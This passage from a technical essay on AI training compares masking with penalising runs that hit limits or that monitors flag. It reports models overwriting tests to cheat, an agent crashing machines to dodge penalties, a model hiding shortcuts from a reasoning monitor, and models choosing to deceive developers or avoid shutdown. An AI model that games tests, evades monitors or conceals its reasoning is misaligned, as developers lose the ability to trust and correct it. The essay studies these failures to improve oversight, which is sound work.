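The final 32-billion-parameter agent improved from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified. Nvidia's recipe for the Nemotron 3 Super model, described in *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, similarly turns on overlong filtering in both software-engineering stages, but gives no reason. In the second stage, an agent has up to 200 turns and an hour to finish.

*SWE-Master* (2026) tried Together AI's masking on another 32-billion-parameter agent and got the opposite result. The reward declined continuously and training collapsed. Early in training, about 20% of runs hit a limit, often because the agent kept writing and rewriting tests without submitting its patch. When the researchers graded the unsubmitted patches, about 24% solved the problem, so roughly one run in twenty had produced a correct patch but received no reward for it.

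They solved this by submitting the patch automatically when a run hit a limit, and giving it half the normal reward if it passed. With this change, the reward rose steadily and the agent used more turns. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success rate from 57.8% to 61.4%. The comparison does not show whether the automatic submission, the half reward or the removal of the mask mattered most.

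The researchers attribute the conflict with Together AI's result to their agent's earlier fine-tuning and harder tasks. Group size may also have contributed, since their agent attempted each task only four times, compared with eight for Together AI's and 32 in the second Nvidia stage. If 60% of runs on a hard task hit a limit and are masked, a group of four has fewer than two unmasked runs 48% of the time, while a group of 32 almost never does. Such a group has nothing to compare if the baseline excludes masked runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this kind of failure. Masking removed most of each batch, the reward stopped improving, and the training error did not reveal the cause. Raising the length limit so that good long runs could finish solved the problem.

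*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason not to mask runs. Its agents were often stuck in a loop when they ran too long. Discarding those runs removes the examples that would teach the agent not to loop, so looping can become more frequent. The researchers instead subtracted a penalty that grew with each step past a threshold. Their agent improved from about 20% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, but they did not publish a comparison with a masked version.

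The best evidence for masking comes from *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair scientific software. When runs that hit a limit counted as failures, the reward rose at first and then fell below its starting point. The penalty led the model to shorten its turns to less than a third of their original length. It then needed more turns, hit the turn limit more often and received more penalties.

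Geng and colleagues masked the runs that hit a limit but kept their rewards in the group's baseline. Over 30 training steps, the average reward on held-out repair tasks rose from 0.357 to 0.857 for one scientific program and from 0.286 to 0.571 for another. The share of training runs that hit a limit fell from 39.5% to 6.6% for the first program and from 34.1% to 23.8% for the second. The amount of text per turn did not shrink. The held-out sets had only 14 and 21 tasks, and the prompts told the model where each bug was, so the size of the gains may not carry over to other work.

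These results fit the table of baselines. When about 40% of runs hit a limit, including them in the average pushes the model considerably towards finishing. This push weakens as unfinished runs become rare, and a developer may be happy with that if the remaining unfinished runs are attempts at the hardest repairs.

The *SWE-Master* and *ScienceIDE* results also conflict less than they seem to. Both teams found that training deteriorated when every run that hit a limit earned zero, whatever it had achieved. One team responded by grading the unfinished work, and the other by removing its direct influence on the update. Grading provides more information where it is possible, as it usually is for a half-finished patch but not for an unfinished mathematics answer, which has no result to grade.

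### The dispute over masking

The clearest general argument against masking comes from kalomaze, who argues that training should cover the same range of behaviour as deployment, where nobody removes the bad answers. Masking doesn't train the model to avoid the masked behaviour. Masking long answers may also weaken the model on difficult problems, which usually take longer to solve. For developers who want shorter answers, kalomaze recommends giving long ones a lower reward, counting them as failures, or first fine-tuning the model on concise answers. The same reasoning could apply to runs that a monitor flags as cheating, although a monitor can be wrong in ways that a token count cannot.

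*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* independently supports the concern about mismatched data. Midway through training, a software upgrade began to exclude unlikely tokens when the agent generated its runs. Test scores improved at first, then fell after 5 to 10 rounds of training, and recovered once the researchers removed the filter. The cause differed somewhat from masking, since the algorithm was using the wrong probabilities for the tokens that remained. Still, it shows that a filter can raise a model's test scores before it damages training.

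*DAPO* computes the group's average before masking, which kalomaze regards as a second source of bias on top of the masking itself. This objection is less convincing than kalomaze's others. The average does cover a different set of runs from those that train the model, but this mismatch also discourages masked behaviour, and the Skywork experiment went worse without it.

Open-R1, Hugging Face's open project to reproduce a reasoning model, is kalomaze's main cautionary example. Its developers called overlong filtering essential for stability, especially when they reused the same answers for several updates. They later found that the reward kept rising while scores on separate tests fell. They suspected a mismatch between the training and test questions, or in their difficulty. They then reported that raising the number of questions per batch from 32 to 128 had solved the problem.

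That explanation does not convince kalomaze, who sees no steady improvement with larger batches in the published curves. On one benchmark, the run with a batch size of 32 deteriorated and the run with 64 did not, but the run with 128 seemed about to. kalomaze concedes that the runs differed in too many ways to prove that masking was at fault. Open-R1 therefore shows that masking did not prevent the decline, but not whether masking caused it.

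*DAPO*, Together AI, and Geng and colleagues all report that masking made training more stable, which is the main argument for it. However, they usually compared masking with treating an unfinished run as a failure or, in Together AI's case, with rewarding patches that the agent had not deliberately submitted. The results provide little evidence of how masking compares with a gradual penalty or with grading the unfinished work.

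Masking is easier to defend when the model did not cause the fault. *SWE-Master* masks runs whose sandbox fails to start, but grades runs that hit a limit. Penalising failed starts would only add noise. Server failures later in a run affect long runs most often, so penalising those would also teach the model to finish quickly.

But agents can also crash their own machines. Nvidia's recipe blocks commands that an agent could use to shut down the training processes on the same machine, and a separate program stops agents' processes that use too much memory. If a developer masked every run that ended in such a crash, an agent could avoid a penalty by crashing the machine, as Composer did with broken calls. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more selective approach that applies rules to single turns as well as whole runs. The rules separately detect infrastructure failures, which the system keeps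 out of training, and the model's own errors, such as repetition or calls to tools that don't exist.

Broken calls can become more common even when the model hasn't learned to exploit a mask. Early versions of *SynPlanResearch-R1* didn't discard malformed tool calls; they returned an error message and let the model continue. After about 40 training steps, small models still often produced so many malformed calls that training crashed. To tell the two problems apart, a developer could check whether broken calls are concentrated on tasks the model usually fails, as they were for Composer.

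### Slow runs in asynchronous training

The way a training system schedules its work can also cause selection. Some agent runs finish in seconds and others take hours, so hardware sits idle if the system waits for the slowest run before each update. Asynchronous systems avoid this by updating the model while some runs are still in progress.

MiniMax designed *Forge* (2026), the system used to train its M2.5 model, to avoid the bias that arises when the trainer always takes whichever runs finish first. The trainer then sees mostly short, easy tasks at first, and the hard ones arrive later in clusters, which MiniMax says makes training unstable. Forge therefore uses a sliding window over the queue of runs. With 1,000 runs in the queue and a window of 300, for example, the trainer can take any finished run among the first 300, but it cannot take the 301st until the run at the front has finished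 and the window has moved.

MiniMax's problem concerns the order of the runs, and every run still reaches the trainer eventually. The bias becomes permanent if a system also deletes late runs. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* explains that some systems discard runs from model versions that are too many updates old, because training on outdated behaviour can be unstable. Suppose the model updates every 10 minutes and the system drops runs that started four or more updates ago. No run longer than 40 minutes can then contribute, however good it is, so a task that always takes an hour would disappear from training.

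The size of this effect in practice is unknown, since neither source reports how many runs such a rule removes or how hard their tasks were. Developers could measure it by recording the task and running time of every run they drop. They could reduce it by generating longer runs in stages, so each stage finishes within the age limit, or by raising the limit for slow tasks and accepting somewhat older data.

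## When the flag is imperfect: discarding compared with penalising

A length limit always identifies overlong answers correctly, but many flags come from monitors that can misjudge an episode. One kind of monitor is a judge, a second language model that reads each episode and scores it for cheating. Another is a probe, a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activity. Two rates describe a monitor's mistakes: recall, the share of bad episodes it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of good episodes it flags.

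### What gets past the monitor

Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes are bad, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 90 bad episodes and 45 good ones. If the developer discards them, 865 episodes survive, of which 10 are bad, or 1.2%. If 500 of the 1,000 episodes are bad, the same monitor leaves 525 survivors, of which 50 are bad, or 9.5%. In general,

odds that a survivor is bad = original odds × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate)

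This monitor multiplies the odds that an episode is bad by about 0.105, however common bad episodes are. Its false positives hardly affect the quality of the surviving episodes, but they waste data. In the first example, a third of the discarded episodes were good. If only 1% of episodes were bad, 85% of the discarded ones would be good.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measured several monitors on coding answers, some of which cheated by replacing the tests. The last two columns apply the formula to their figures:

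| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Bad survivors if 10% of episodes were bad | Bad survivors if 50% were bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 8.9% | 47% |
| Probe, medium threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 35% |
| Probe, loose threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 2.2% | 17% |
| Qwen3 235B as judge | 67% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 as judge | 87% | 4.7% | 1.5% | 12% |

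The researchers had set the probe's thresholds on other data, aiming for false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The loosest threshold flagged four times as many good coding answers as intended, so a developer should measure a monitor's errors on the data it will filter.

The formula gives the number of bad survivors but not their type. Suppose 80 of the 100 bad episodes are obvious cheats, which the monitor catches 99% of the time, and 20 are subtle ones, which it catches 54% of the time. Its overall recall is still 90%, and about 10 bad episodes survive. About nine of those ten are subtle, although subtle cheats were only a fifth of the bad episodes. If a model trained on the survivors still cheats in 100 of the next thousand episodes, but only in the subtle way, the monitor will miss about 46 of those cheats.

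Running the same monitor on the remaining episodes would not reveal the problem, since they have all already passed it. A developer needs a different check, such as having people read a random sample of these episodes.

Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with simulated ones, which they created by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training, probably because random mistakes don't consistently spare any one type of cheating. Accuracy before training was also a poor predictor of how well a judge would work. The judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were about 86% and 85% accurate beforehand, but the models trained with them solved 12.7% and 19.4% of the test problems, respectively.

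### Slowing cheating or reversing it

Wong et al. call masking "screening". They exclude flagged answers from the policy update and from the group's average reward and standard deviation, but still include them in a separate term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

With the survivors-only baseline from the previous section, training pushes a model neither towards nor away from an action whose runs are all masked. But when the monitor misses some cheats, those cheats receive the full reward and training reinforces them.

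The two-action calculation from the previous section extends to this case. Let C be the reward for passing the tests, q the chance that an honest attempt passes, r the monitor's recall, f its false-positive rate and P the penalty for a flag. Assume that cheating always passes. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the push towards cheating is proportional to:

- C(1 − q) with no monitor;
- C(1 − q) × (1 − r)(1 − f) / (share of answers that survive) with masking;
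- C(1 − q) − P(r − f) with a penalty.

Masking with an imperfect monitor can weaken the push towards cheating but never reverse it. With 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, masking reduces the push to 11% of its original strength when 10% of answers involve cheating, but only to 18% when half do and 51% when 90% do. Masking becomes less effective as cheating spreads, which may be why some of the training runs below went from almost no cheating to a great deal.

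A penalty reverses the push if P is greater than C(1 − q) / (r − f). In Wong and colleagues' coding task, C and the standard penalty were both 3, and the model initially solved about 20% of the problems. At that success rate, the penalty must be at least 2.8 for a monitor with 90% recall and 5% false positives, 3.8 for the Qwen3 235B judge, and 5.8 for the probe with the medium threshold. The standard penalty was therefore probably too small for the judge and the probe, even at the start of training.

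All three expressions shrink as q rises, so cheating should be less of a problem on easier tasks. Wong and colleagues found this when they replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones, which raised the initial success rate from 20% to 49%. The share of unmonitored training runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. Across runs with and without monitors, cheating started about 70 steps later on average.

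### Experiments with a test-overwriting loophole

The task is to solve programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. A grader checks each answer by calling a function named run_tests(), which the prompt mentions by name. If an answer defines its own function with the same name, that function replaces the real tests and can let a wrong solution pass. The researchers count an answer as cheating if it passes only its own tests. The model, Qwen3-4B, is small and almost never cheats before training.

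The researchers published a first round of experiments in December 2025, with three training runs of 200 steps for each method. Without a monitor, the trained models cheated on about 79% of test problems. With a perfect monitor, which used the true labels, penalising reduced this to about 0% and masking to 0.9%.

The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. Across all monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four masking runs but only one penalty run. However, masking preserved slightly more coding skill, about 2.3 percentage points at equal monitor accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). A penalty applies to the whole answer, so a false alarm discourages everything in a good solution, while masking only leaves that solution out of training.

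In one of the failed masking runs, a probe flagged more and more answers until it was masking over half of each batch. The probe's accuracy had fallen early in training, and the cheats it missed had more influence on training because fewer other answers remained. For example, 10 missed cheats are about 4% of a full batch of 256 answers, but 10% of a batch with 100 left. Heavy masking can also leave a group with only failed attempts and one missed cheat. The cheat then has the highest reward in the group, so training reinforces it.

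The 2026 paper, which repeated each experiment ten times and trained for 400 steps, found worse results for both methods. With real monitors and the standard penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. Models trained with the judge solved only slightly more problems than before training, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Even with a perfect monitor, the model learned to cheat in four of the ten masking runs.

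Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better, while small or rare ones did not stop it at all. However, a stronger training signal from a monitor makes a model more likely to learn to evade that monitor, so Wong and colleagues recommend masking rather than penalising when the monitor is a probe. They found no benefit from masking when the monitor was a judge.

Cheating on tests may also lead to wider misbehaviour. In Anthropic's November 2025 study of reinforcement learning on its production coding tasks, models that learned to cheat also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. Preventing the cheating was one of three remedies that worked. Researchers who repeated the experiment with open models consistently reproduced the cheating but saw the wider misbehaviour only in some models and runs.

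### What perfect discarding leaves behind

Cheating can spread even when training never uses a cheating answer. Wong and colleagues trace this to their definition of cheating, which covers only wrong solutions. The filter therefore keeps answers that replace the tests but also solve the problem. It also keeps answers that replace the tests and then fail the replacement tests. Training on these answers can spread the habit of replacing the tests.

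Selection bias probably helps test replacement spread. Suppose 100 answers replace the tests. Of these, 35 solve the problem, 60 pass only their own tests and 5 fail even those. A perfect monitor masks the 60 cheats. Of the remaining 40 answers, 35 earned the full reward, a success rate of 88%. If honest answers to the same problems succeed 35% of the time, replacing the tests looks far better than leaving them alone, and training encourages it. This is Armstrong's deletion example with cheats in place of interrupted episodes. Penalising the 60 cheats would keep them in the average. The standard penalty exactly cancels a cheat's reward for passing, so answers that replace the tests would average 35% of the full reward, the same as honest ones. A larger penalty would bring their average below that of honest answers.

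One remedy is to flag the habit as well as the cheating, which is why Wong et al. paired masking with more sensitive monitors. Flagging a correct answer that replaces the tests is a false positive by the strict definition, but masking it removes an example of the habit. A developer who tunes a monitor only to reduce false positives could make this problem worse.

Habits can also survive in a model's reasoning. In 2025, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems in which one test case was wrong. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the wrong one, and it did so in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per problem, kept only the honest ones and checked many of these by hand, which left 146 examples.

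The model cheated less than before when the researchers fine-tuned it on these examples with the original instruction left in the prompts. When they removed the instruction before fine-tuning, the model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. This increase was nearly as large as the one from fine-tuning only on cheating answers with the instruction left in.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. The filter checked only the final code, so training still taught the model to think about the tests in a situation where it previously wouldn't have. The researchers did not train a version on the code alone, which would have tested this explanation more directly.

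The result applies mainly when a developer generates data with one prompt and trains with another. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, to make a model behave as if it had received an instruction when it hasn't. The version that kept the original prompt improved, so the result doesn't show that ordinary filtering backfires.

Discarding can also miss traits that leave no visible trace in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A monitor reading these lists would have nothing to flag. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were of different types.

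Because of this fact, training other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples can test whether subliminal learning explains the result of the honest-answer experiment. In that test, cheating rose for GPT-4o and fell for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both cheated often before training. In each case, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may have contributed for GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was largest.

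### The case against penalising

A penalty can do more damage than masking when the monitor is wrong. Wong and colleagues tested a graded penalty that rose with the probe's suspicion score, so almost every answer lost some reward. At the highest setting, where the maximum penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution, the model collapsed in 40% of runs and gave almost no correct answers in them.

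In one such run, nearly all the answers the probe flagged were false positives. Honest but wrong attempts lost reward, while a few useless answers, such as a function that returned its input, lost almost none. These useless answers scored highest in their groups, and training reinforced them until they dominated. Only 12 of the study's 670 training runs collapsed, two of them for a different reason.

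Penalties can also hide behaviour that a developer would otherwise see. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

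If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model mentioned fell by about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded the problem was shrinking.

The run was small and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

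Masking might not have avoided the problem either. If a developer masks every run whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, only unmentioned shortcuts can earn rewards, so their share should still grow. It would probably grow more slowly than with penalties, because masking does not directly discourage the model from mentioning shortcuts. It is safer to base both masking and penalties on what the model did, and to use its reasoning only for investigation.

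Losing this visibility matters more as models do longer tasks on their own. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers typically use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. When AISI tested models before release, it found that several properties that make this possible were weakening.

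### Choosing between them

The choice between discarding and penalising depends partly on how many episodes a developer can spare. Wong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, where it could get partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Penalties based on a probe did not reduce this agreement. The researchers then switched to masking, used easier questions and lowered the probe's threshold. In tests before training, the probe flagged 75% of the bad answers at this lower threshold, but also 48% of the good ones.

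Unjustified agreement fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the partial credit, and medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Discarding half of the good answers did little harm because the model could quickly generate more. Replacing discarded runs would be much harder for a coding agent whose runs take hours or a robot that needs a human supervisor.

The same approach was much less effective in a third task, writing short biographies, where the model could raise its score by inventing details. The probe caught 68% of bad biographies in tests before training, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to invent details. The full set of changes reduced invention by 9 percentage points, and masking was slightly less effective than penalising. With penalties, a stronger judge with a lower threshold reduced invention by 86 points.

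Penalising is therefore the better choice when the monitor catches most bad episodes, rarely flags good ones and is applied to actions the model controls. Masking is better when false alarms are common, new runs are easy to generate and cheating is still rare. With either method, developers should record how many episodes the monitor flags and keep a second monitor out of training to check the results.

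No method in Wong and colleagues' study eliminated cheating without some loss of performance, and they stress that monitoring is no substitute for well-designed tasks. In the coding task, a developer who knew about the loophole could run the real tests somewhere the model's code cannot replace them.

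## Content filters on training text, images and human preference data

Developers also filter data that no agent produced, such as web pages, captioned images and people's judgements of chatbot answers. A classifier scores each item for something such as sexual content, and a script deletes every item that scores above a threshold the developer chose. This also removes everything else in the item. A web page with one obscene word may also contain a court ruling, and a violent photograph also shows a street, clothes and a person of a particular age and sex. If a feature is more common in flagged items than in others, deletion makes it rarer in the data, just as deleting flagged episodes makes near-failure states rarer in a log.

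### Women in DALL·E 2's training images

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 post, describes this side effect in unusual detail. DALL·E 2 generated images from text and was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. To remove graphic violence and sexual content from this data, OpenAI wrote a description of each category, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier.

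OpenAI then improved the classifier in rounds. To reduce false positives, people labelled images that the classifier had flagged. To raise recall, OpenAI took known bad images that the classifier tended to miss, searched the dataset for similar ones and had people label those. It set the final threshold to catch nearly all the bad images, even though this also removed many good ones, because a developer can train a model on new material later but can't easily remove what it has already learned. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

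To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one with the flagged images and one without. The filtered model produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced mostly men and the filtered model almost exclusively men. OpenAI suggests that the original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

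OpenAI measured the shift by counting words in the captions. The filter made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9%. This drop is small compared with the change in the pictures of chief executives. There may have been larger shifts in particular kinds of image that the overall count doesn't show, or the model may have amplified a modest imbalance.

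OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images then show cats, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. For its real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate how likely an image was to come from the original data instead of the filtered data. An image with an estimate of 80% got a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories of image instead of the filter's exact rule.

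With these weights, "woman" was only 1% less frequent than in the original data, and "man" was 1% more frequent. (The post lists the two words in the opposite order here, but the earlier values it repeats show which figure belongs to which word.) After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed bias. Weights only work for categories that still have some images left after filtering.

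For the next version, OpenAI also relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women, but the output was still not representative. People in images from an early version were mostly white, young and female.

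The amount of data a filter removes doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does. OpenAI removed almost a quarter of DALL·E 2's dataset by deleting near-duplicate images, and human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained without the duplicates.

### Word lists and toxicity scores

Similar problems had already appeared in text. C4 is a large dataset of English web pages used to train many language models. Its creators dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without this filter and examined what it had removed in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

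When 100,000 of the removed pages were sorted into 50 groups by topic, only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic groups. In a small sample of removed pages that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

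The list also removed 42% of pages in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These dialect labels are rough because they come from an automatic classifier trained on tweets. The removal rates imply that African-American English made up only about 0.11% of pages before the list was applied, and the list worsened this shortage by reducing the share to 0.07%.

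Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Deleting every episode that contains a server crash favours short episodes for the same reason.

Classifiers are more flexible than word lists, but they can remove far more than their target. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored C4 with Perspective API, which estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Only 0.6% of the pages were rated at least 50% likely to be toxic. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the data left by three thresholds, the mildest of which removed 15% of the pages. They also tried filtering the model's output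 with a separate classifier instead of filtering the training data.

The last two columns show how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was more likely toxic than not:

| Method | Share of C4 kept | After a non-toxic prompt | After a toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Remove pages scoring above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Remove pages scoring above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
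| Remove pages scoring above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| Filter the output only | 100% | 5% | 31% |

Filtering the output worked better than even the strictest filter on the training data. But output filtering requires control over how people run the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

The strictest training filter made the model predict text about as poorly as a model a third of its size trained without filtering. Its prediction error rose by 7% on the least toxic pages and 34% on the most toxic ones. The error also rose more on text about actresses than about actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English.

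People who rated the models' output agreed that filtering had reduced toxicity. But after strong filtering, they considered most of the output that Perspective API still scored as highly toxic to be harmless. About 30% of the flagged continuations from the most strictly filtered model contained the word "gay". A developer who judged progress by the score alone might keep tightening the filter and lose more harmless text with little or no further reduction in toxicity.

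*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces this kind of bias to the labels used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so classifiers learn to associate both the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity. The researchers tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including further training on non-toxic comments. One of the methods, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model, raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Checking the results with another classifier trained on the same labels could miss the problem.

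### Whether a model needs toxic examples

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to write it but also worse at identifying it. This trade-off matters because developers now train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them from producing toxic text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested how the two stages interact. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus enough text from the notoriously offensive forum 4chan to make up 0% to 25% of the total. They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates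 text.

The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP):

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
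| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the untreated model more toxic, but it made models treated to suppress toxicity less toxic. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity with the same internal directions as other concepts, so suppressing toxicity interferes with those concepts. In their account, more toxic examples give toxicity a more distinct representation.

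The advantage with strong steering is smaller than it looks, because the steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. Medium steering damaged the 4chan model about as much as strong steering damaged the clean one. Compared at those strengths, the 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The results for DPO and weak steering do not have this problem, because each damaged both models about equally.

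The clean data had also been filtered with C4's word list, so the experiment compares training on a substantial amount of toxic text with training on very little. It does not show that a developer should add 4chan posts to ordinary web data, which already contains some toxic text. Anyone who releases a model without further training should expect the extra toxicity shown in the first row.

### Removing facts and removing examples of behaviour

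Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged pages that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers. The strong version deleted every flagged page, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version sent flagged pages from the last stage of training to a classifier, which kept nearly half of them.

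The filtered models scored near chance on questions about biological threats when they could not compare the answer options. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, such as text from a web search.

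O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason why filtering works for this knowledge but less reliably for toxicity. A specific laboratory finding appears in few documents, and a model that has never seen it can't easily reconstruct it from unrelated pages. But insults are made of ordinary words, and harmless text contains plenty of anger and contempt, so a model can learn to insult people from filtered data while having few examples of what counts as an insult. As with discarded episodes, deletion reduces coverage in both cases. Developers want less coverage of dangerous facts, but a model needs coverage of a bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

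This distinction is still a hypothesis, and the boundary may not be sharp. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models can acquire dangerous abilities by combining information from harmless documents. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether missing information fully explains the tamper resistance in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, because resistance can change with how a model's weights are arranged, even when its outputs stay the same.

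Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, support the case for filtering knowledge and show how to lose less harmless text. They removed medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Deleting whole documents reduced the largest model's medical ability to that of an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Replacing only the medical tokens with a placeholder reduced it to that of an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering tokens also did less damage to knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

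Filtering can change a model's behaviour too, but adding good examples may work better. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed most discussion of AI from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which cut the data by about 9%. The models then chose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving developers or avoiding a shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31%. A third model, trained on all the original data plus synthetic stories about well-behaved AI (about 1% of its training data), chose it 9% of the time. On questions that the researchers had not used to write the stories, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%. Combining the filter with the stories worked about as well as the stories alone.

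Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra stories about badly behaved AI. At first, this raised its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. After every model received the same further training, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained without extra stories, much as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. The model trained on stories about well-behaved AI still made the fewest.

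Developers can also rewrite flagged text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that deleting harmful pages loses valuable information, such as the history of lynching and the Holocaust. They had a language model rewrite these pages to explain why the material was harmful, and turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. Together with filtering and other changes, this reduced the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. O'Brien and colleagues found that variants of the project's filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

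### Missing comparisons in preference data

Content filters can leave a different kind of gap in RLHF, where a reward model learns to score answers from people's comparisons. Most reward models assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

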